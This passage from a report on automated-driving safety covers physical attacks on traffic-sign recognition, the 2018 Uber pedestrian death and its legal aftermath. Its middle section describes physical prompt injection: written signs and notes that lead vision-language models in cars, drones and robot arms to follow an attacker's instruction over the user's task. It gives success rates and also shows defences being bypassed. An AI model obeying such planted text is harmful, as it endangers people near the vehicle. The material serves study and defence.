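McAfee told both companies about the problem roughly three months before publishing. Neither planned to fix the existing cars. Mobileye said its newer cameras handled such signs, and a 2020 car with the latest version did not misread them in what McAfee called very limited testing. Tesla had already stopped using Mobileye's cameras, and its newest models at the time did not seem to read speed signs. According to Fortune (2020), McAfee did not consider the flaw a serious risk to motorists.

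In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) made a Tesla Model X brake by projecting an ordinary picture of a pedestrian onto the road, without stickers or a computed pattern. They also inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* instead gives the time needed as about 400 milliseconds for Tesla's system and 125 for a Mobileye device. A driver could easily miss an image shown for either length of time.

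Nassi and colleagues call these images phantoms. They think the Tesla reacted because its software probably treated a doubtful object as real, even when the radar and ultrasonic sensors detected nothing. This rule is sensible for preventing accidents, because braking for nothing usually does less harm than hitting someone, but it also makes it easy for an attacker to stop the car. As a countermeasure, they trained four small networks to check whether an object's light, surroundings, surface and depth looked right. In their tests, the combined system detected 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real objects. They kept Tesla and Mobileye informed by email for several months but report no fix by either company.

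### Four production cars, thirty combinations

In each of these demonstrations, researchers chose one or two systems and worked on them until an attack succeeded. This proves that an attack is possible, but gives little evidence of how a typical car would respond to a sticker designed on another model.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested such attacks on four recent car models. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they list five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which four they used. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, with one car able to do both, so there were five functions to attack in total.

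Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector. These were the stop-sign stickers from the 2018 follow-up, an attack from 2019 and another from 2022. The original researchers had not released their code, so Wang's team consulted them and rebuilt all three attacks. On the original research models, the rebuilt versions worked about as well as the published ones, or better. The team computed each attack on two public detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars. They tested all 30 combinations of three attacks, two detectors and five functions, running each three times.

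The tests took place on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. A driver approached the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would have needed it, which meant before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign, since these cars show a new limit only when it starts to apply. All five functions worked every time with unaltered signs.

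The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, it hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. One used the 2018 stickers and the other the 2019 attack, each computed on a different detector. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transfer to other models. Published results were a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the best reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had demonstrated it on a commercial vehicle. The 2018 stickers had a reported rate of only 18.9%.

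Four of the five functions resisted all six attack set-ups, while the fifth failed to detect the stop sign in two of them. The 6.67% average therefore understates the risk for that car. Owners can't find out which car it is because of the anonymity agreement, but Wang and colleagues did report the problem to its manufacturer.

Three runs per combination is not many. A sticker that worked 30% of the time would fail all three runs in about a third of such tests. Wang and colleagues explain that testing one car already took over two hours, and that the light would have changed too much during a longer session. Their estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023 is also generous, because it counts all sales by the five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of them.

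### Why a stored sign is hard to hide

Wang and colleagues investigated why attacks that worked well on research models did so badly on cars. They parked each car, held up a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, took the sign away and waited for up to a minute. Then they drove past where the sign had been. In every trial, three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. An ordinary tracking program, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically drops the object within about three seconds after it disappears from view. The three cars had stored the sign's type and location, and they kept both until they passed the spot.

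It makes sense for a car to store the signs it detects, because a stop sign still applies if a lorry blocks the view for the last few metres. But this means that an attacker trying to hide a sign must fool the car at every moment when it could otherwise detect and store the sign, while a fake sign only has to be detected once.

Suppose the camera can detect a sign from a distance d, the car travels at speed v, and the system needs a view lasting t seconds to store what it sees. The approach then contains about m = d/(v·t) separate moments. If an attack hides the sign at each moment with probability p, and a fake registers at each moment with probability q, then

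chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach = p^m

chance that the fake registers at least once = 1 − (1 − q)^m

If a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign as it passes, a patch that works 90% of the time at each chance hides the sign for the whole pass only about 12% of the time (0.9 to the twentieth power). A fake sign that works 10% of the time at each chance is detected at least once in about 88% of passes.

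This calculation is simplified because it treats the moments as independent. One frame looks much like the next, so a sticker that fails at 12 metres will probably fail at 11 as well. The more alike the moments are, the closer both results come to the single-moment figures of 90% and 10%, but memory never makes hiding easier or faking harder.

This also changes what the older experiments imply. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames, and under that rule stickers that work in 84.8% of frames would nearly always succeed. If a car instead stores the first clear reading, a few correct frames among the remaining 15.2% could be enough for it to recognize the stop sign.

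To see how much this matters, Wang and colleagues repeated the three hiding attacks outdoors on research detectors. They measured the success rate at each distance, then used a more detailed version of the formula above to estimate the rate for a whole approach at 25 to 35 mph. The table shows results for attacks made with full knowledge of the detector and for attacks transferred to six other detectors.

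| Hiding attack | Full knowledge: average over distances | Full knowledge: whole approach | Transferred: average over distances | Transferred: whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 stickers | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| 2019 attack | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| 2022 attack | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The 2018 stickers show how an average can mislead. When designed with full knowledge of the detector, they hid the sign in every frame taken from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames taken from 5 to 10 metres. A car that remembers the signs it has detected would usually pick up the sign at that closer range. For fake signs made with the 2019 method, the estimate rises instead, to 87.6% with full knowledge of the detector and 64.2% when the attack is transferred to another detector.

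Memory can't fully explain the results on the cars. The one car without memory resisted all six attack set-ups on its stop-sign function, while the car that missed the stop sign did have memory. Differences between the recognition models must matter too. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor, and they could not inspect the commercial systems to settle the question.

The rooftop tests may also have made cars with memory look more resistant than they would be on a street, because the cars travelled at only 5 mph. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, but at 30 mph it takes less than four. If the system needs one second to store a sign, then by the formula, a patch that works 90% of the time would hide it in about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. Wang and colleagues chose 5 mph for safety, since it was the limit in the car park.

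### Fake signs and infrared light

If memory favours fake signs, attacks that create a sign should work better on real cars than attacks that hide one. Some direct evidence for this comes from *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, late 2025). The researchers used an image generator to make posters that look like logos or street art but that detectors recognise as signs. They drove two production cars from leading brands past the posters, ten times for each placement, while a passenger watched the displays. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs.

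The gap between 97% and 6.67% can't all be due to memory, because the attacks, the signs and possibly the cars were different. Ma and colleagues list the small number of systems and signs as a limitation. They also measured what appeared on a screen rather than how the cars drove. They tested emergency stops only in a simulator, where the car stopped for their fake stop sign in all ten trials and never stopped for three older kinds of fake. The simulator's camera recognised older fakes, but only when the car was too close to respond in time. A fake that is recognised once can make a symbol appear on the dashboard, but it may have to be recognised early to make the car brake.

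People were harder to fool. Of 121 volunteers, 21% thought the new posters showed a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Filters designed to detect adversarial patches did not solve the problem. One cut the attack's success rate to 44% but also reduced detection of genuine signs to 4%. Another preserved 97% of genuine detections but let 83% of the attacks through.

Other researchers have tried to make the changes harder for people to notice. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, confined their patches to the edge of the sign, away from the numbers and symbols that drivers look at, and succeeded up to 90% of the time on research models. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, left the sign untouched. They printed a pattern on transparent film and projected it onto the sign with an infrared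 torch. People can't see infrared light, but many car cameras can, because a filter to block it would cost money and weaken their view at night. The equipment costs less than $50 and is small enough to hide behind a bush.

The infrared attack fooled recognition models in up to 100% of tests, including some with the camera in a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. The attacker computes the pattern by feeding pictures to the target model and reading its confidence scores, which requires more access than Wang and colleagues assumed. Zimmer and colleagues also built a detector for such patterns that performed well in their tests. They informed Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla and two sensor makers.

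A car could also compare the camera's reading with a map, which might have exposed an 85 mph reading on a 35 mph road. Zimmer and colleagues caution that maps are often missing or out of date for new roads and construction zones. They also expect that a car that sees a 20 km/h sign where its map gives 80 will probably brake anyway. Wang and colleagues checked websites and manuals for 13 brands whose cars read signs, and for 12 of them found no evidence that the cars used anything except the camera.

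### The record on real roads

Nobody appears to have documented a road injury caused by an attack of this kind, whether with stickers, a projected image, a fake sign or infrared light. The few direct statements on the subject are old. In 2020, Security Affairs quoted an early version of the phantom research, which said such attacks had "not yet been encountered in the wild" because attackers had to approach the scene and risk exposure. Tesla told Keen Security Lab in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by anything in the lab's research, and McAfee described its own work as "highly academic at this time".

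None of these statements comes from a systematic search of crash records, and such a search could easily miss a case. A projected image leaves nothing behind, and a strip of tape on a sign looks like ordinary vandalism. To recognise an attack, investigators would probably need camera footage from the seconds before the crash and a reason to look for an attack in it. Attacks still seem more likely to be very rare than common and hidden, because most of the tests on production cars changed only a display that a human driver could ignore, and pulling a sign down is simpler.

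No injuries have been recorded, but researchers have warned manufacturers. From 2019 onwards they described specific attacks to Tesla and Mobileye, and later to other companies, usually before publishing them. The dates of those messages could matter when a court decides who pays after a crash at an altered sign.

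## Written signs that redirect vision-language models

An ordinary sign recogniser picks from a fixed list of signs, so it can't correctly identify a handwritten board that a road worker has propped against a cone. Developers can't collect training pictures of every improvised message, so engineers hope that vision-language models will handle the ones that are missing. These models are trained on enormous amounts of text and images, and can often interpret unfamiliar scenes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes around it may be clear, but the model can still advise the car to turn around. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand, and describes the model as giving "hints" in situations "far outside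 its standard training data".

A model that acts on written messages can also act on one that a stranger has put up. Chatbots have a similar weakness, called prompt injection, in which a model asked to summarise a web page follows instructions hidden in the page. In a vehicle, the camera captures the words. The model usually reads them correctly but wrongly treats them as authoritative, unlike in attacks that use pixel changes or stickers to make a model misread what it sees.

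### The CHAI experiments

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this weakness on four systems. The first was a drone in a simulated city that had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. A second drone system, CloudTrack, searched for a vehicle that matched a written description. DriveLM, a research driving agent, answered a series of questions about six photographs of a street and chose an action such as braking or turning. The fourth was a small robotic car running a variation of DriveLM. The researchers ran each system on two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5 8B.

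This is a black-box attack in which the attacker queries the model, but the attacker also knows the vehicle's task and its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Burbano and colleagues consider this realistic because such prompts often leak or appear in product documents. A program searches for a single sign that works across many pictures of the scene, choosing the words first and then the appearance.

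A sign that simply states a command often fails to redirect the model. In two early attempts on DriveLM, a sign told the car to go while pedestrians were crossing in front of it, and the model correctly chose to stop. When the researchers changed only the appearance of one of these signs, the same words worked. In the landing task with GPT-4o, tuning the sign's appearance raised the attack's success rate from 25.5% to 72.8%. Nobody is sure why appearance matters so much, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026).

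The best success rates on the pictures used to design the signs were 72.8% for landing and 81.8% for driving. For tracking, the paper's introduction gives a best rate of 95.5%, but its detailed results show 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer on new pictures and on the real robotic car with printed signs in two positions.

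| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, false sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, false sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving (DriveLM) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robotic car | 4.3% | 87.8% and 92.5% | 17.4% | 54.3% and 42.1% |

InternVL chose the attacker's driving action a third of the time with no sign present, and adding the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer such mistakes without a sign but followed the signs more often. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its better reading, which would mean that reading better also made it easier to attack.

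The tracking result is the highest of the three but the least like obeying a command, because the attacker's text was a false label on a decoy car. Researchers have known for years that labels can override visual evidence. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models whose accuracy fell by 26% on average when misleading words appeared in the picture. The driving tests come closer to a true command. On the robotic car, GPT-4o wrote in its explanation that moving forward could cause a collision, but then concluded from the sign that it was safe to proceed.

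For comparison, the researchers used full access to a third model to compute a conventional adversarial pattern for the landing task. The pattern succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image, and 40% when it covered 64%. A maker who has tested only against computed patterns therefore knows little about how the system will respond to words.

### How close this is to a car on the road

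None of the four systems is for sale. The driving tests used still photographs, the drones flew in simulators, and the robotic car drove in a university corridor. The systems used off-the-shelf models with no extra training for driving or flying.

Waymo's commercial driverless cars use such a model differently. The company considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control, and combines their hints with data from cameras, radar, detailed maps and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A separate program then checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law. That check would probably have stopped the corridor robot from driving into the obstacle in front of it. It might not reject a needless turn down a clear side road, since such a turn is legal and physically safe.

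Other designs let language shape the path more directly. According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), one part of Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo writes out its reasoning, and another plots the path from that text and the camera data. *GridDriver* (2026) changed the text input to a different onboard model while keeping the pictures the same. Reversing a turn instruction shifted the planned path towards the new direction, and even instructions to make impossible turns moved it slightly. Since the researchers supplied this text, the test doesn't show that a roadside sign would have the same effect. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software warns that relying on a single model for the whole task adds risk, a view that favours Waymo's own design.

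### "Road Closed" and "Turn right"

The simplest defence is to make the model ignore all text in the scene, but then it will also drive past a "Road Closed" sign. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied both this error and the opposite one, in which the model obeys text it should ignore. They edited photographs of real streets and told a model to drive ahead. In one picture it turned right because a roadside advertisement read "Turn right", an error they call fail-open. In another it drove on despite a "Road Closed" sign, which they call fail-closed.

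These driving cases are single demonstrations. The measured rates come from image editing and household robot tasks, in which the researchers added either a helpful notice or a misleading instruction to the picture. They counted the model as following the added text if its plan was closer to that text than to the user's request.

Most of the seven models could read the text well, but they didn't always respond to it sensibly. In the comparison below, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions, but it also disregarded 96% of the helpful notices. A safety test containing only attacks would give a perfect score to a model that ignored every sign.

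Chang and colleagues propose a defence that calls the model three times. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the scene. The second compares the list with the user's request and a set of safety rules, and classifies the text as a genuine constraint or a distraction. The third plans the action based on that classification.

| Model | Misleading text followed, no defence | Misleading text followed, with defence | Helpful text followed, no defence | Helpful text followed, with defence |
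|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 3.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

Both added steps are necessary. With only the listing step, Gemini followed 36% of the misleading instructions, because it now detected them but had no way to judge them. With only the judging step, it followed almost none of the helpful instructions. In a related test on GPT-4o, a filter that removed all embedded text stopped every attack but also blocked every helpful notice.

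Most of the gain comes from genuine signs, which are surely far more common than false ones. Suppose a vehicle meets 1,000 written signs meant to affect its driving, and one of them is false. At GPT-4o's rates, the undefended model would ignore about 350 genuine signs and have an 8% chance of following the false one. A text filter would remove that 8% risk but ignore all 999 genuine signs, while the three-step defence would ignore about ten. Rates from image editing won't carry over exactly to roads, but most of the gain would still come from genuine signs at any plausible mix of the two.

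The defence is slower because it makes three calls instead of one, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the delay could be a problem in driving. When attackers used full access to the model to compute pixel noise, misleading instructions still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time under the defence, compared with 8% or less under ordinary JPEG compression. Once the second step accepts a sign as genuine, the planner drops the user's request and follows the sign alone, so an attacker who fools the second step gains more control than they would without the defence. Chang and colleagues expect attackers to adapt, and given the record of earlier defences against adversarial examples, it seems wise to wait for such attempts before trusting the figures.

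### Tests from later in 2026

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, separated noticing a message from complying with it. They placed printed notes beside fruit and coloured baskets, photographed the table from above and asked three models to plan a robot arm's next move. Over 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. In 99.9% of the successes, the model mentioned the note in its written reasoning. The success rate is therefore roughly a product:

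chance of success ≈ chance that the model mentions the note × chance that it complies, given that it mentions it

GPT-4o mentioned the notes 35.1% of the time and complied in 76.7% of those cases, or about 27% overall. Gemini mentioned them more often (52.1%) but complied less (56.4%), while Qwen was lower on both, at 24.2% and 20.7%. Plain labels never worked on any model. Giving the robot a fuller sorting rule made GPT-4o and Gemini more vulnerable than a simple command did, because it gave some notes a rule to replace.

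Telling the models to ignore text in the scene cut the attacks' success rate to 0.3% on Gemini but only to 6.7% on GPT-4o. Blanking out the text stopped every attack without harming the sorting, which did not require reading. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that blanking out text could seriously impair a robot that has to read medicine labels, and a car has the same problem with road signs.

A false message can also do harm by delaying a model's answer. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, used text in road scenes to make models reason longer, which slowed their answers by up to 6.96 times, or 4.74 times with printed text.

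All these models are at least a generation old, and tests of written signs on the newest ones do not seem to have appeared yet. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) is the nearest substitute. It tested thirteen newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, on web page tasks. Their average success rate fell from 77.4% to 43.2% when a misleading chart replaced an honest one. A misleading chart does not contain instructions, so the result is little evidence of whether models obey written signs, but it suggests that stronger models still act on visual information without checking it.

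Following genuine signs is also difficult for driving software. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) tested driving planners in simulated scenarios covering 34 traffic signs, and standard planners scored between 2.9% and 9.0% overall. Extra training raised one planner's score from 5.9% to 72.3%, with the car obeying the sign in 96.6% of runs. Recognising false signs becomes more important as cars obey signs more reliably.

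### Promising competence in untested situations

A company that installs a vision-language model to interpret unfamiliar signs expects its cars to meet them, so after a crash it would struggle to argue that misleading signs in general were unforeseeable. Its advertising may also count against it under the consumer-expectations test, since a buyer told that the car understands novel scenes might reasonably expect it to ignore a billboard. The company can't realistically exclude written text from the operational design domain, because the car has to obey road signs.

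Test scores can't fully support such a promise either, because it concerns situations that the tests left out. But a designer can limit the harm that bad output from the model could do. *SAGE* (2026), a design for steering vehicles through roadworks, lets the language model influence the choice of path only through an explicit, measurable channel. If the model's output is missing or rejected, the software chooses a path from the geometry of the road. Engineers could test such a limit by deliberately feeding the planner wrong output and measuring how far the car departs from a safe path, without guessing what a stranger might write on a sign. Waymo's independent check on each path serves a similar purpose, but neither of its posts reports how the system performs when a sign is misleading.

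## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo XC90 hit and killed her at 39 mph. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, which was in control at the time. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. Nobody had tampered with the road or the software. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), this was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle.

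The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board is a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame. Its investigators had the car's recordings, which showed no sensor fault. The road was dry, and street lights lit Herzberg's path. A standard, ISO 21448, now covers hazards that arise without any malfunction.

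### How the software lost track of her movement

Uber's system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, and classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted each object's path from its previously detected locations, called its tracking history, and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary.

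Whenever the software changed an object's class, it treated the object as new and stopped using its tracking history. A program can detect sideways movement only by comparing an object's current and earlier positions, so each change of class removed the evidence that Herzberg was walking across the road. The car was traveling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, and she was coming from its left.

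| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
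| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. This would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the plan was no longer possible.

Her movement was quite regular. When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central median. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 20 feet from that kerb, so she had walked roughly 10 feet in 1.7 seconds. At that pace she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in about 2.4 seconds and enter the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software detected her partly in it. The positions are approximate, but a program that had stored both and extended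 a straight line through them could have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead.

### One second without braking

Uber capped the system's deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which deceleration could increase at 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the software classed the situation as an emergency and delayed braking for one second. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently.

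After the one-second delay, the software would brake as hard as its limit allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact. In Tempe, the delay lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

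The delay probably mattered less than the failed predictions before it. Within Uber's braking limits, a car at 44 mph needs about 134 feet to stop, and this one was about 243 feet from her 3.9 seconds before impact. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under the same limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. Braking as hard as the tyres and road surface allowed would have slowed it much more. Uber later removed the delay and raised the second limit fourfold. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

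### An ordinary crossing that the design left out

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier technical document from the same investigation, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned people the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's speed and direction, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

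Any classifier might label a person pushing a bicycle inconsistently. This became dangerous because the system's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk and also discarded the tracking history. Engineers could have changed both design choices without improving the recognition.

Uber had some grounds for calling the crossing unusual. Herzberg crossed illegally at night, in a dark coat, and her bicycle had no side reflectors. Her blood contained enough methamphetamine to suggest impairment. Signs on the median directed people to a crosswalk 380 feet away. That stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years, and Uber's cars had not hit a pedestrian in any of their 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode.

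The software only needed to allow for the possibility that a person already in the road would keep walking, although these details make the crossing sound rare. Uber knew that people crossed this way. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company also permitted testing at night, on city streets and at up to 45 mph, so the crossing took place within its chosen operational design domain.

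Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that over 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections and nearly 75% in the dark. He called the crash "predictable and avoidable". The evidence supports him, because even if the harm is described fairly narrowly, for example as a car hitting someone who crosses a city street away from a crosswalk, this was an ordinary case that the designers had left out.

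A tester could also have revealed the problem by pushing a bicycle across a closed track in front of the car, and a reviewer reading the design could have noticed that it did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it and to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere. In a simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself. The new version also included other improvements, so the result does not show how much these two changes contributed.

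### The factory brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system took control. Volvo and Uber explained that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes could not prioritize one command over another when they conflicted.

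Volvo simulated the crash with its own system active, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle in 20 ways. Braking gave her time to walk clear in 17 of the simulations, and the car hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at close to 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, tried a standard XC90 on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

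The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. In a lawsuit, the factory braking system would have been useful evidence of a reasonable alternative design, since Uber created the risk by disabling it. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo which system would take priority, and left the factory braking on.

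### What Uber expected of its operator

Uber's plan for emergencies depended on an attentive person, and Vasquez wasn't watching the road. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 34% of the time. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

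Phone records showed that Vasquez's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time. NHPR reports that her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber staff on her work phone.

People are poor at watching for failures in a machine that rarely fails, a problem researchers call automation complacency. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal post, questions whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That argument is weaker for a test operator, whose job was to watch continuously rather than wait for an alert, but it is a reason for companies to plan for lapses.

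Uber instead removed some of its protection against them. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to monitor the driving and one to record unusual events. To run more cars, Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, with a simpler tablet to help. Other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two operators per car, according to Fortune (2019).

Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found that 18 operators had broken the ban on phones. Uber fired nine and retrained the others. The unit had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager. Arizona did not require Uber to submit a safety plan before testing with a person in the car.

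The Board voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor "the driving environment" and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip (Insurance Journal, 2019). It found that Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture", as did Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

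In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, who writes about human error in accidents, objects to this ranking. He argues that the Board correctly described how routine trips wear down a driver's vigilance and then inexplicably named the driver as the cause. His criticism is fair regarding Uber's responsibility, because the Board itself called her distraction a typical effect of complacency that Uber had failed to control. Robert Sumwalt, the Board's chairman, also emphasized the company's role more than the formal wording does. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of actions and decisions by Uber. An attentive driver, better software or the factory brakes could each probably have prevented the death, so the Board's finding of probable cause doesn't settle how a court should divide the blame.

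### A settlement, and charges against one person

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within eleven days. Their lawyer called the matter "resolved" and did not reveal the terms (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*).

The criminal case took more than five years. Prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). On 4 March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons in her letter (Polk, 2019). She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, because the video probably misrepresented the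 conditions that night. The NTSB adopted its final report eight months later.

Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) left the offence undesignated, so the court could later classify it as a misdemeanour. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, and that with only one person in the car a crash was a question "not of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Because of the plea, no jury heard the evidence about the phones or Uber's software.

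The settlement also meant that no court decided whether Uber was negligent or whether its design was defective. Strict product liability would have fit the case poorly, because it applies to commercial sellers and Uber was testing its own prototype. A negligence claim would have fit better, but federal law bars any part of an NTSB report from evidence in a civil damages case, so the family would have had to prove Uber's choices through other evidence.

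Even a trial might not have settled whether the software was acceptable. American employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work, so the family could have sought damages from Uber for Vasquez's inattention alone. If they had also sued over the design, Uber might have argued that her inattention was an intervening act. That defence looks weak because Uber had already caught 18 operators using phones. A judge or jury would still have had to decide how much Herzberg's own crossing reduced the damages. They would also have had to divide fault between the design and the person at the wheel, as a jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

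## ISO 21448, the engineering standard for hazards that are not malfunctions

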